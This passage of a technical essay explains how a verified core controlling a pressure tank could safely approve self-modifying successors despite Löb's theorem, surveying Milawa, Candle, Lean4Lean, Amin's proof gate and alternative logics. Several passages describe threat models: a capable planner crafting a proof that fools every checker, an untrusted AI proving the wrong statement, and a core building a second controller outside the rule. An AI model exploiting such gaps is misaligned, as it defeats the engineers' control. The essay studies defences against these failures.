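| B | The planner, with A's core checking | 1 | One | B and C |
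| C | The planner, with B's core checking | 0 | None | C |

The number of inaccessibles goes down only within this one guarantee. C's core uses the same logic and the same rule as A's, and it can approve a version D. Covering D as well requires t = 3, which means assuming three inaccessibles at the start. None of the cores has an axiom saying that inaccessibles exist, since LCA(t) appears in their proofs only as a condition. The engineers have to believe that the condition holds. The cores therefore don't get weaker from one generation to the next, and the engineers cover the whole chain with a single assumption, that LCA(t) holds for every t.

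The inaccessibles do not help a version verify its own control routine. At t = 0 the condition provides none, so plain HOL has to prove the routine safe. HOL is already strong enough to prove that PA and all the theories PA+n are consistent. Engineers who want more strength can change the condition in (R) from LCA(t) to LCA(t+5). The argument still works, because the theorem holds for any property in place of Safe, and every version can use five inaccessibles to verify its routine. This number stays at five through any number of replacements. It cannot rise, because a core that uses LCA(t+5) cannot approve a successor that uses LCA(t+6).

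Model polymorphism only partly meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's demand for naturalistic trust. A version that verifies its routine by assuming five inaccessible cardinals can use an unseen lemma from another machine only if the lemma's proof assumes at most four. Two machines with the same assumptions therefore cannot fully rely on each other.

As with κ, the goal has to divide into steps, and here each step is a generation. A promise to answer every vent request eventually can meet this condition if the engineers require each version to answer all its requests before it hands over to its successor. This requirement makes the promise part of Safe(0, v).

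### What the universes cost

ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. If κ is such a cardinal, the sets built in fewer than κ stages form a model of ZFC. ZFC together with one inaccessible therefore proves that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC alone cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem. Each further inaccessible adds strength in the same way.

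| What the engineers want | What Fallenstein and Kumar's theorems assume | Compared with ZFC |
|---|---|---|
| To trust a single proof in plain HOL | One inaccessible larger than the type of individuals | Not provable in ZFC |
| A guarantee through t replacements | t nested inaccessibles | Stronger with each increase in t |
| A guarantee through any number of replacements | LCA(t) for every t | Stronger than ZFC with any fixed finite number of inaccessibles |

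For the last row, Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a Mahlo cardinal would be more than enough. They describe it as an inaccessible κ with κ inaccessibles up to it. The standard definition is stronger: every closed and unbounded set of ordinals below κ must contain an inaccessible. An infinite sequence of inaccessibles with one more above them all is enough for the scheme, so neither property is needed. The existence of such a sequence follows from the axiom that there is an inaccessible above every cardinal, which *Inaccessible cardinal* lists among the statements that ZFC cannot prove. Some algebraic geometers already use universes of this kind for convenience. They were also used in the literature behind Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although few people think the theorem depends on them.

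A core that uses HOL could rely on a much weaker assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that an inaccessible is strictly more than a model of HOL requires. Smaller universes, which satisfy Zermelo's axioms but not all of ZFC's, would also suffice. ZFC proves that these exist and that any number of them can be nested, so a version of LCA(t) that required only these universes would be provable in ZFC. Fallenstein and Kumar chose inaccessibles because set theorists know them well, and because deriving the basic axioms from a familiar assumption gives some assurance that the axioms are stated correctly. A core that used ZFC itself would still need a stronger assumption, because ZFC cannot prove that a model of ZFC exists.

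Engineers who only want to keep the pressure within L don't have to believe that inaccessible cardinals exist. In that case Safe(t, A) is a Π1 statement, since one chain of accepted versions and one bad tick would refute it. To trust a proof of such a statement, they need only assume that HOL together with LCA(t) is consistent, which is weaker and less controversial.

Stepping down is easier to justify for a core that uses ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares note that a single inaccessible is enough to show that every finite level above ZFC is consistent, so a plant could start at level 10^18. A reviewer similarly argued that repeatedly adding reflection axioms would allow any finite number of successors. Soares replied that this helps in a sense but doesn't address the underlying problem, which is that the best available models of abstract reasoning cannot handle reasoning about themselves. The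 plant's engineers could reasonably side with the reviewer, because they only need the tank to work.

### What has been built

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the certificates, the derivation of the set-theoretic axioms from an inaccessible, and the reflection theorems, including the one with LCA(t). They did not build a self-replacing system. In their paper, Safe(t, v) stands for any property of two numbers, and the argument about the operating system and the remark about Mahlo cardinals are both informal.

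The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had the paper reviewed anonymously in 2016. One reviewer noted that it had no worked example and that nobody seemed to have written an executable checker for inner HOL's proofs, which a real core would need. The reviewer also warned that the approach might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. Soares agreed with this overview and added that the work was meant to push program verification toward tools for safety-critical systems that change while in use, and that MIRI did not aim to build practical AI out of theorem provers.

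The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a recommended grant of $36,750 to Kumar for the next stage. In slides about the project, Kumar (2017) said the aims of an implementation were to find out whether all the details work and how hard they are to get right. The test environment was MIRI's *Botworld*, a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules) in which an agent's program is part of the world, so self-modification is an ordinary event in that world.

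Progress was slow. In 2016 Soares reported many practical snags, some of which required changes to HOL4. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, interviewed Kumar after the attempt. Kumar's team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what building a prototype agent would take, but proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had turned out to be a massive undertaking. Creighton reports neither a finished theorem nor a working agent.

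A more recent project, emberian's public code repository *svenvs*, stopped at the same point. It describes a system in which a verified theorem prover checks every modification, including modifications to the prover itself. The project assumes without proof that a sound prover can certify a successor with a stronger logic. According to the documentation, this should follow from Fallenstein and Kumar's LCA library, and the proof is missing because of processor and memory limits rather than a gap in the logic. Upgrades that keep the same logic, such as a faster proof checker, do not need this assumption.

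## Keeping one fixed logic and proving each new checker against it

An upgrade that leaves the logic alone needs no set-theoretic universes. Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume a very large type because they wanted a core to conclude that whatever its successor proves is true. A core can also ask for less, and approve a new proof checker K′ once it has a proof in T of

(F) For every x and φ, if K′ accepts x as a proof of φ, then Prov_T(φ).

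Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because it restricts the step from Prov_T(φ) to φ, and (F) concludes only Prov_T(φ). To prove (F), an engineer shows how to turn anything K′ accepts into a proof that follows T's original rules. (F) is a fact about two ways of writing proofs, and it holds whether or not T's theorems are true. Unlike the faster checker in the first section, which had to agree with the old checker on every input, K′ may accept arguments that the old one would reject for skipping steps, as long as the missing steps exist.

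### Milawa's eleven levels

Jared Davis built a working theorem prover, Milawa, on this principle. Davis's dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009), starts from a Level 1 checker that accepts only the most primitive inference steps. Davis considered it simple enough that ordinary human review could establish its soundness. The later levels are more complicated, and each is installed only after the level before it has checked a proof.

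Davis and Myreen (2015) describe the mechanism in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. Milawa's kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp, and the first 800 define the Level 1 checker. The "switch" command replaces the current checker with a new one. The kernel obeys it only after the user has proved that whenever the new checker accepts something as a proof of a formula, a fully detailed proof of that formula exists that Level 1 would accept. Davis and Myreen call this the fidelity claim. The current checker checks the proof of this claim, but the claim always refers to Level 1, so every level is tied to the same logic, however many switches came before it.

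The benefit is shorter proofs. Moving the brackets in a chain of "or"s takes eight steps at Level 1 and a single step at Level 2, which adds 26 rules of this kind. Later levels add case splitting and rewriting, and Level 11 can apply a whole sequence of automated tactics as one step. Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one moderately difficult theorem about Milawa's own evaluator:

| Level | Size of the proof (millions of list cells) | Time to check it |
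|---|---|---|
| 1 | Construction failed after using more than 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 3 minutes |

Level 11 proves nothing that Level 1 couldn't prove in principle, but Level 1 could not handle this theorem in practice, so an upgrade can be very useful without adding logical strength. Proof size also explains why Davis needed so many levels, since a Level 1 proof of the fidelity claim for Level 11 would have been far too long to write down. Even the claim for Level 2 took 421 definitions, 4,188 theorems and 1.7 GB of proofs, most of it groundwork that the later levels reuse. The full sequence has 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and its proofs fill 8.4 GB.

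Milawa's fidelity claim is about a function defined in the logic, but after a switch the kernel runs a compiled program. To connect the two, whenever the kernel adds a function definition to the logic, it gives the Lisp system the same definition. Some functions, such as "a proof of φ, if there is one", have a logical definition but no method of calculation. For these, the kernel installs a program that stops with an error.

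### A rule for a chain of cores

Milawa's kernel stays in place through every switch, but an upgrade removes the tank's old core. The old core's successors will approve later cores without it, so the engineers need a condition that carries over from each core to the next.

Repeating (F) is not quite enough, because (F) states only that a proof exists, and a consistent theory can prove that a proof exists when none does. The theory U from the first section, which is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, is itself consistent. But U proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves that U is inconsistent and hence that every statement has a proof in U. U therefore proves (F) even for a checker that accepts any text as a proof of anything, and a core that relied on U would install that checker.

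The remedy is to require the proof itself, on record. The derivation below applies this to the tank; it is original here and has no published source. Suppose all the cores share a log that none of them can alter, and define:

I(K) is the statement that, whatever the planner submits, K issues a command c only if the log contains a T-proof of Safe(c) and installs a core K′ only if the log contains a T-proof of I(K′).

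The definition refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma permits. I(K) is a Π1 statement because, for any particular submission and clock tick, a program can check whether K has acted and whether the required proof is in the log.

The engineers prove I(K0) in T for the first core, K0, and then install it. This is ordinary program verification, since K0's code checks a proof before each action. The same proof works for an exact copy of K0. With small changes, it also works for a successor that searches for its own proofs by a new and better method, because I(K′) depends only on the check that K′ makes just before it acts. This is the ambitious successor that caused the difficulty in the first section. Nobody has to predict its commands, so the rule satisfies the Vingean principle.

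Let D be the statement that K0 and all the later cores in its chain issue only safe commands, whatever the planner submits.

T does not prove D. Suppose K0 issues any command for which the planner submits a T-proof of safety, and let d be the command that T proves unsafe. If T also proved Safe(d), the planner could submit that proof and K0 would issue d, contradicting D. D therefore implies that T has no proof of Safe(d), and so that T is consistent. T can carry out this reasoning, so if T proved D it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The difficulty arises even before any upgrade. T proves Safe(c) for each command c that K0 issues, since the proof is in the log, but it cannot prove the general statement D.

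T together with Con(T) does prove D:

1. I(K0) holds, because T proves it.
2. Suppose I(K) holds for some core K in the chain, and K installs K′. Then the log contains a T-proof of I(K′). A consistent theory's Π1 theorems are all true, and I(K′) is Π1, so I(K′) holds.
3. By induction, I holds for every core in the chain.
4. So for every command c that any of these cores issues, the log contains a T-proof of Safe(c). This is also a Π1 statement, so c is safe.

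The engineers assume Con(T) once, in their own reasoning, and this covers a chain of any length. No core has Con(T) as an axiom. Every core uses the same theory T, so the theory does not get weaker from one generation to the next. Since D implies Con(T), a weaker assumption would not have been enough.

How much reflection the engineers must assume depends on what "safe" means. If each command had to be a routine that eventually answers every vent request, step 4 would need uniform reflection for Π2 statements, and the other steps would stay the same. With full uniform reflection for T, again assumed once, the engineers could cover any property they can express in arithmetic. This doesn't contradict Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem about 2-consistent theories, because only the engineers, and not the cores, draw conclusions about the tank from a successor's proofs.

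Milawa shows that full proofs can be too long to store, so a real log would need a shorter form. K′ could record compressed proofs, provided that T proves that a certain program with a known limit on its running time would expand every such record into a T-proof. I(K′) would still be Π1. Davis verified each of Milawa's tactics in much this way, by writing a slow version that builds the whole Level 1 proof and then proving that it always succeeds, which means the slow version never has to run.

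### Two relaxed criteria that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper considers other ways to accept "provably safe" in place of "safe", and two of them fail in opposite directions. One replaces Safe(b) in the criterion of action by a statement ψ(b) for which

ψ(b) ↔ (Safe(b) or Prov_T(ψ(b))).

T proves ψ(b) for every action b, including the command d that bursts the tank. The second alternative alone gives T a proof of Prov_T(ψ(b)) → ψ(b), and by Löb's theorem T then proves ψ(b). So, contrary to what was hoped, a series of claims about provability doesn't have to end in an actual proof of safety. ψ(b) is in effect Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, and the mention of safety makes no difference to it.

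Like ψ, I(K) refers to itself, but it has "and" where ψ has "or", so a core cannot replace the proof of Safe(c) with a proof about successors. If K issues d without a proof, a finite calculation shows that I(K) is false.

The other criterion allows nested provability. Let θ(b) be the statement that b is safe, or that T proves b safe, or that T proves that T proves b safe, and so on to some finite depth. If T is sound, acting on proofs of θ(b) is harmless, because each of these statements implies that b is safe. But a core that uses this criterion cannot approve a successor that uses it. From the successor's code, the core can prove that T proves "there is a depth at which b is provably safe". It needs to conclude that there is such a depth, but T can't prove that every existence claim it proves is true. No other argument in T can fill this gap, because if T proved Prov_T(θ(d)) → θ(d) for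 the dangerous command d, Löb's theorem would give a proof of θ(d), which is false if T is sound.

So ψ lets everything through and θ does not tile. The stack also appears in a chain that follows the rule I. T can prove that K0's commands are provably safe. It can in general prove only that the commands of K0's successor are provably provably safe, and each generation adds another "provably". The chain keeps going because no core has to collapse the stack; the engineers do that from outside, using the log and Con(T).

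### What the rule gives up

The cores can never adopt a logic stronger than T. T + Con(T) proves the safety of the routine that opens the inlet only if it finds a contradiction in T, but T does not. A successor that acts on proofs in T + Con(T) could issue this routine without a T-proof, so I is false of that successor and T does not prove I for it. Every core in the chain will therefore reject both the successor and the routine, however capable the cores become in other ways. The cores can still improve their speed, their search methods and the format of their proofs. They can even reason in a richer vocabulary, for example about sets of numbers, if T proves that the resulting safety proofs can be converted back into T-proofs.

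I(K) also holds for a core that issues no commands and keeps installing copies of itself, and for one that leaves every vent request to its successor, as in the procrastination paradox. Davis and Myreen note that it would be "perfectly safe, though not useful" for Milawa to install a checker that accepts no proofs. In a plant, installing such a checker could be serious, because it would prevent all later upgrades.

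The engineers can add conditions to I to prevent this. They could require K to answer each vent request within 60 seconds and never hand over control while a request is pending. They could also require K to prove, before installing K′, that K′ accepts every proof that K accepts. I(K) is still a Π1 statement with these additions, so the derivation still works. The engineers would have to supply a vent command that is always available and comes with a safety proof, since otherwise a core could face a deadline with no permitted action.

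The rule also treats installing a core as a special kind of action, and this problem is harder to patch. Suppose a command makes a robot arm build a second core next to the tank and wire it to the valves. The rule treats this as an ordinary command c, so K needs a proof of Safe(c). T must then prove that the tank stays safe under the second core's control, which brings back the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about programs that trust only copies of their own source code. The engineers could extend the second half of I(K) to cover machines built by robot arms and any other case they think of, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that would not need such a list.

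### Who vouches for the first checker

Con(T) and the assurance that the first checker implements T both have to come from outside. Davis and Myreen supplied both for Milawa, using HOL4. Milawa's logic is fairly weak, with induction only up to ε0, so HOL can define truth for its formulas and prove its rules sound. They then proved that the kernel's current checker accepts only formulas provable in Milawa's original logic, and that "switch" preserves this invariant. This is essentially the induction in steps 2 and 3 above, carried out for a real program.

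Davis and Myreen extended the proof down to machine code. Milawa runs on Jitawa, a Lisp system they wrote for it, which has about 8,200 verified machine instructions. Their final theorem is that Milawa, running on Jitawa, either stops with an error message or reports only true formulas as theorems. A full run through all the levels took five days, about eight times as long as on a standard Lisp system, and the project took about four person-years. The work uncovered two small bugs in the kernel, which careful readers had missed even though both appear in the text of Davis's dissertation. Neither bug seems to allow a false theorem, but they are evidence against relying on human review alone for a kernel of this size. According to Davis and Myreen, one still has to trust HOL4 and the computer it ran on, their model of the processor, the operating system, and the definitions in the final theorem.

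A prover for a stronger logic has fewer places to turn. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), set out to verify HOL Light, a prover with a kernel of about 400 lines, inside HOL Light itself. By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot prove HOL consistent, so Harrison proved two results on either side of it:

- HOL with one extra axiom proves HOL consistent. The axiom provides a size that is larger than that of the natural numbers and stays out of reach when one takes all the subsets of any smaller set. Ordinary set theory proves that such a size exists.
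- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The second result is useful even though it covers a weaker logic. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and they produced contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof for the weaker logic would have exposed them. A bug could have let HOL Light "prove" itself correct. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug never seen elsewhere would appear only in these proofs, and pointed out that a different prover, Isabelle/HOL, could recheck them. His model of the kernel left out the rules for making definitions and represented some features of the code only approximately.

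Later work filled these gaps. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) added the rules for definitions and produced a verified kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) presents a complete clone of HOL Light and proves, again in HOL4, that every theorem its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. Users can type in new programs while Candle is running. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle compiles these programs with the CakeML compiler, and the proof covers this too. The outside assumption is again that there is a type whose members behave like Zermelo's sets.

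Lean, which has become popular for mathematics and software verification, is less far along. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, which is written in C++, but it can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. In a later version of the paper, Carneiro reports a correctness proof for parts of the kernel and a soundness bug that the work uncovered. The equivalent of Con(T) is still missing. Lean's logic has an intended model in set theory, which requires inaccessible cardinals, but according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), as of January 2026 nobody had formalized the proof that the logic is sound in that model.

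Carneiro's project resembles MetaRocq, which describes the logic of the prover Rocq (formerly Coq) inside Rocq. MetaRocq has a verified checker for the core of that logic. The proof that the checker always finishes assumes that every calculation with well-typed expressions ends. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove the assumption.

A recent incident shows why proofs about a checker's code matter as much as the logic. Many people guard against bugs by running several checkers, and the Lean community (2026) has a public "kernel arena" that compares five of them. But a *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* (2026) describes a bad proof that got past both the official kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker. The official kernel failed to inspect one part of certain definitions. Nanoda inspected that part, but an unrelated bug made older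 versions accept what was there. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel. One person involved suggested that strong AI models can now find such bugs, which would explain why the two came to light within about a week of each other. A plant's operators should expect the same from a capable planner, which can search for a text that fools every checker at once. Agreement between unverified checkers does not rule out such a text, but a proof of (F) for the checker's actual code would.

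### Proofs from AI systems, and Amin's gate

If one chain of checkers took four person-years, upgrades would be rare. In 2026 the work needed for such proofs began to fall quickly. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the first version of a Lean proof for *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026), a paper on the rules by which a programming language rejects ill-formed programs, working from a draft of the accompanying technical report. People and AI systems have maintained the proof since, and it now runs to about 3,600 lines. The researchers carefully compared the Lean definitions and theorem statements with those in the paper.

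A proof checker cannot make that comparison. A correct proof of the wrong statement is worthless, and an untrusted author might prefer to prove the wrong statement. Rule I limits this danger because the core constructs the statement I(K′) from the code of K′, and the planner supplies only the proof. People still have to define I correctly, but only once.

Amin bases a general proposal on this division of labor. A self-modifying system has three parts: the part that changes, a small trusted gate, and a proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a search program. The proposer must submit the evidence the gate requires. Programming languages that let programs rewrite their own interpreter have existed since the 1980s, but researchers largely gave up on them because proving anything about the programs was so hard. Amin argues that this has changed because proof checkers now work at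 scale and language models can write both the modification and its proof.

Amin's example is a tower of interpreters, in which each level runs the program below it and is data for the level above. A program may change how the level above it applies functions if it supplies a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, which means roughly that programs that already worked keep their results. For example, the gate allows a change that makes using a number as a function mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) is still 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. Since each allowed change is a conservative extension, so is any series of them.

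The gate's own policy can change too, but only through the gate one level up. This is more flexible than the rule I, which fixes the policy permanently. It doesn't escape Löb's theorem, because the evidence at each gate is a proof that Lean's kernel checks, and the kernel's logic stays the same whichever level of the tower changes. Amin lists as open questions the proof theory of such repeated reflection and which combinations of system and gate are inherently incompatible.

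### Is a fixed top level acceptable?

Soon after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper appeared, readers suggested a rule much like I. An agent could verify that its successor acts only on T-proofs of safety and builds only successors under the same restriction. The suggestion came with the objection that such agents could never improve their fundamental logic.

This matters little for a plant, because the engineers choose T and can choose a strong one. Stepping down uses up a level with each upgrade, but the rule I lets every core stay at T+1000 forever. The engineers assume only that T+1000 is consistent, which follows from the soundness they already had to believe in. They could also use Lean's logic, which proves, for any fixed number of inaccessible cardinals, that ZFC with that many is consistent. It is hard to imagine a valve that would need a stronger logic. If one did, the engineers could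 replace the logic by hand, with the same risks as when they refill a core that has run out of levels.

The objection is stronger for a system meant to do the engineers' work. Mathematicians have adopted new axioms when they found good reasons for them, and a reasoner bound by I could find the same reasons but be unable to act on them. It also could not explain why the rule is good, because the argument that the tank stays safe needs Con(T), which no core in the chain can prove. A core therefore follows I only because its program makes it, without having concluded that this protects the tank. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for an agent that could reach that conclusion.

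There is a similar disagreement about machine learning. One side would accept a fixed learning algorithm, as long as what it learns can become very capable, because this seems easier to reason about than a system that can rewrite all of itself. The other side replies that the learned system may contain agents with their own plans for self-improvement, and that keeping the algorithm fixed does nothing to exclude them. A verified core protects better against such agents because, even if the planner contains any number of them, they can affect the valves only through proofs that the core checks, provided that the engineers have left no other way to reach the valves.

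## Logics that drop one of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem

The proposals described so far work around Löb's theorem in logics where it holds. Another approach is to look for a logic in which the theorem fails or does no harm. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) uses very weak arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) weakens the usual logic of belief, and *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adds a new predicate to arithmetic.

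The ten-line proof of Löb's theorem uses the first four items below and starts from the fifth.

| What the proof uses | Who gives it up |
|---|---|
| Self-reference: a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then A" | None of the three |
| D1: if A is provable, the theory proves that it is | None of the three |
| D2: if A → B and A are provable, so is B | Willard |
| D3: if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable | Willard, and Ahrenbach for knowledge and belief |
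| The starting assumption: if A is provable, then A | Weaver, who settles for "if A is provable, then A is assertible" |

A core cannot give up self-reference, because any theory that can describe programs and proofs has the diagonal lemma.

### Arithmetic that may run out of numbers

Stephen Kleene showed how to add to a theory an axiom that reads "no proof of 0 = 1 exists from these axioms, including this one". Adding it to PA gives a theory that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Willard looked for theories weak enough to remain consistent with such an axiom added.

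D2 and D3 both require a longer proof to exist. A longer proof has a larger code number, so a theory can derive these conditions only if it proves that large enough numbers exist. Willard therefore builds arithmetic from operations whose results never exceed their inputs, such as subtraction, division and logarithm. The theory can still express "x times y is z" using division, but it does not prove that every x and y have a product.

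How much growth a theory can afford depends on which proofs it declares free of contradiction. An ordinary proof may use any earlier result as a lemma. A semantic tableau starts from the negation of the goal and breaks it into simpler pieces until every case contains a contradiction, without using lemmas. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, sorts the possibilities, which also rest on work by Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay:

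- Some theories that do not prove that every number has a successor can prove that no ordinary proof from their axioms ends in a contradiction.
- Theories that do prove it cannot, under mild conditions.
- Some theories that prove that every two numbers have a sum can still prove that no tableau from their axioms yields a contradiction.
- Most theories that prove that every two numbers have a product cannot do even that.

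Doubling a number adds one binary digit, while squaring it roughly doubles the number of digits. Multiplication therefore soon produces numbers large enough to encode the proofs that Gödel's argument needs.

The exception for tableaux is easily lost. Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, allows lemmas that are Π1 or Σ1 statements, but the incompleteness theorem applies again if lemmas can be one level more complex. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, proves that the exception also fails if a tableau may use every instance of "φ or not φ" as an axiom, because these axioms can shorten proofs.

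The theories keep a good deal of mathematics. For each Π1 statement Φ, Willard adds the axiom "if PA proves Φ, then Φ", so the theory has all of PA's Π1 theorems, rewritten without addition and multiplication. If PA proves that the pressure stays within L, or that no run of a successor issues a command without a safety proof, the theory proves it too. A claim that a program finishes on every input is Π2, and the theory often cannot prove it. The weakest of these theories do not prove that every tick of the clock has a next tick.

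A core that reasons in such a theory can prove its theory consistent, but it still cannot prove statement (3), that every command with a safety proof is safe. In PA, (3) follows from consistency, but only because PA can prove that any calculation of the pressure can be expanded into a proof. Willard's theories cannot show that this longer proof exists. No other argument can establish (3) in these theories either, since Willard proves that no consistent theory with all of PA's Π1 theorems proves its own reflection principle for every Π1 statement.

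These theories do prove a "tangibility reflection principle": if the theory proves Φ, then Φ holds for all numbers up to x, provided that numbers somewhat larger than x exist. When Φ is only about numbers below a fixed bound, the restriction makes no difference. The theory therefore proves "if Φ is provable, then Φ" for all such statements, including ones it cannot prove, which is an exception to Löb's theorem. For PA, the same principle would amount to Con(PA).

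The principle would let a core approve a successor, though Willard does not discuss successors. Let B be a number large enough to encode any record of the tank over the next year. Every core acts only on a proof that no record numbered up to B will show a pressure above L. If a successor uses the same theory and the same standard, its parent can conclude that the successor's commands are safe for the year. This requires reflection for all commands at once, and Willard reports that a uniform version of the principle is also consistent. The successor can approve another successor in the same way, using a larger B if needed. The theory never gets weaker, and the engineers need to assume only that PA's Π1 theorems are true.

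The drawback is that no core can prove anything about its successors without a time limit. B is also awkward to write down. With one tick a second and 100 bits for the state of the tank at each tick, it has more than three billion binary digits. In a theory that does not prove that every number has a successor, the proof has to contain a number of that size in full. A theory with addition can reach B more easily, but it can then trust only proofs that do without most lemmas. Such proofs can be more than exponentially longer than ordinary ones, so the core could not trust a successor that uses an ordinary theorem prover.

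### Belief without introspection

Philosophers and game theorists describe ideal reasoners with logics of knowledge and belief, in which Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". The usual logic of belief assumes that the agent believes all theorems of the logic, draws the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and never believes a contradiction. The first three assumptions are D1, D2 and D3 for B.

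Ahrenbach points out that these assumptions contradict each other once the agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs:

1. The agent does not believe 0 = 1. Equivalently, B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.
2. Line 1 is a theorem, so the agent believes it.
3. By Löb's theorem for B, the agent believes 0 = 1, which contradicts line 1.

The usual logics of knowledge have Kφ → φ as an axiom for every φ, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every statement, including 0 = 1.

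Defenders of these logics can reply that their language contains no such self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people can understand such sentences, and that game theorists already use a form of self-reference when they define common knowledge. The second point is weak, because one can define common knowledge without the particular sentence that Löb's proof needs. The defenders' reply doesn't work for a core, because that sentence can be constructed in arithmetic.

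Ahrenbach proposes dropping D3, so that an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. This gives two logics, each with a weaker condition on belief. In the stronger logic, the agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. In the weaker one, the agent believes φ only if it does not *know* that it fails to know φ.

Both logics are still inconsistent for a self-referring agent, because they keep Kφ → φ and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let φ be a sentence equivalent to ¬Kφ. If the agent knows φ, then φ is true, so the agent does not know φ. Hence ¬Kφ is a theorem. Since φ is equivalent to ¬Kφ, it is also a theorem, so by the rule the agent knows φ, which contradicts ¬Kφ. This argument does not use D3. It is essentially the paradox of the knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Ahrenbach's counterexamples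 to Löb's theorem use diagrams of possible worlds, which do not guarantee that such a φ exists.

If we remove K, the remaining logic of belief is consistent. To see this, let the agent's beliefs change in stages, so that at each stage it believes exactly what was true at the stage before. A proof uses the rule "the agent believes every theorem" only finitely often, so its conclusion is true from some stage on and can't be a contradiction.

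However, the remaining logic cannot support an upgrade decision. If "the core believes φ" means that the core's theory proves φ, then D3 is a theorem of arithmetic, and no choice of axioms for B can remove it. If B means something else, the core needs one axiom that B covers whatever its successor proves and another that any command believed safe is safe. Together these give (3), and Löb's theorem applies again. The tank core would lose the ability to reason about its own beliefs and still could not draw a conclusion about the tank.

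### A predicate for what one may assert

Weaver leaves provability as it is and adds a predicate □, where □A means that A is assertible, or in other words that A has a perfect rational justification. It obeys six axioms:

1. □(A or B) ↔ (□A or □B)
2. □(A and B) ↔ (□A and □B)
3. If □A(n) for some n, then □(for some n, A(n)).
4. □(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, □A(n)
5. □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
6. Capture: A → □A

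The logic has no "release" axiom, □A → A. It is intuitionistic, so "A or not A" does not hold automatically, although Weaver adds it back for statements of pure arithmetic.

The theory must omit both release and excluded middle, as a version of the liar paradox shows. Let L be equivalent to ¬□L. If L holds, then □L holds by capture, which contradicts ¬□L. So ¬L is a theorem. With release, □L would imply L, contradicting ¬L, so ¬□L would hold. But ¬□L is equivalent to L, so the theory would be inconsistent. With excluded middle for □L, the theory would prove □(0 = 1).

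All the conditions of Löb's theorem hold for □, since axiom 5 is D2 and capture implies D1 and D3. A consistent theory with these axioms therefore proves □A → A only when it proves A.

Let S be PA or an extension of it in the language of arithmetic. Weaver's theory S_□ adds the axioms for □ and a further axiom that all these axioms are assertible. S_□ verifies its own soundness in the sense that it proves that every theorem of S_□ is assertible, because its axioms are assertible and each step of inference preserves assertibility. It also proves that its consistency is assertible. For each number g, S_□ proves that g is not a proof of 0 = 1 in S_□, because either a calculation confirms this, or g is such a proof and S_□ proves everything. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and axiom 4 combines them into □Con(S_□).

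Weaver proposes a "box rule", under which a machine that may act on A may also act on □A. This is safe for the tank if S is sound, because S_□ then proves no false statement of arithmetic, nor any such statement with boxes in front of it. The rule solves the problem of the theorem prover across the room, because a core that learns that the prover has proved Safe(c) in S_□ can conclude □Safe(c) and issue c. The rule also works when the core proves "A or Prov(A)" without knowing which holds, since □A follows either way.

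The core cannot show that the rule is safe. All the axioms would remain true if every sentence were assertible, so S_□ cannot prove that any sentence is not assertible, even 0 = 1. The rule can also be unsafe if S is unsound. If S is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, S_□ proves □(0 = 1), and a core using the box rule would pass every command.

Weaver treats a successor that acts by itself as a harder case, because its parent has to vouch for whatever it may do. One answer is to let the second machine only prove theorems, which reduces the problem to the previous one. For a successor that does act, Weaver considers machines M1, M2, M3 and so on, all using the same theory. Mi acts only on a proof that its action achieves □^κi G, meaning the goal G with κi boxes in front. The theory does not say what the numbers κi are, only that κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1, and so on without end.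 M1 can approve M2 as follows, provided it can also prove that M2 will do something:

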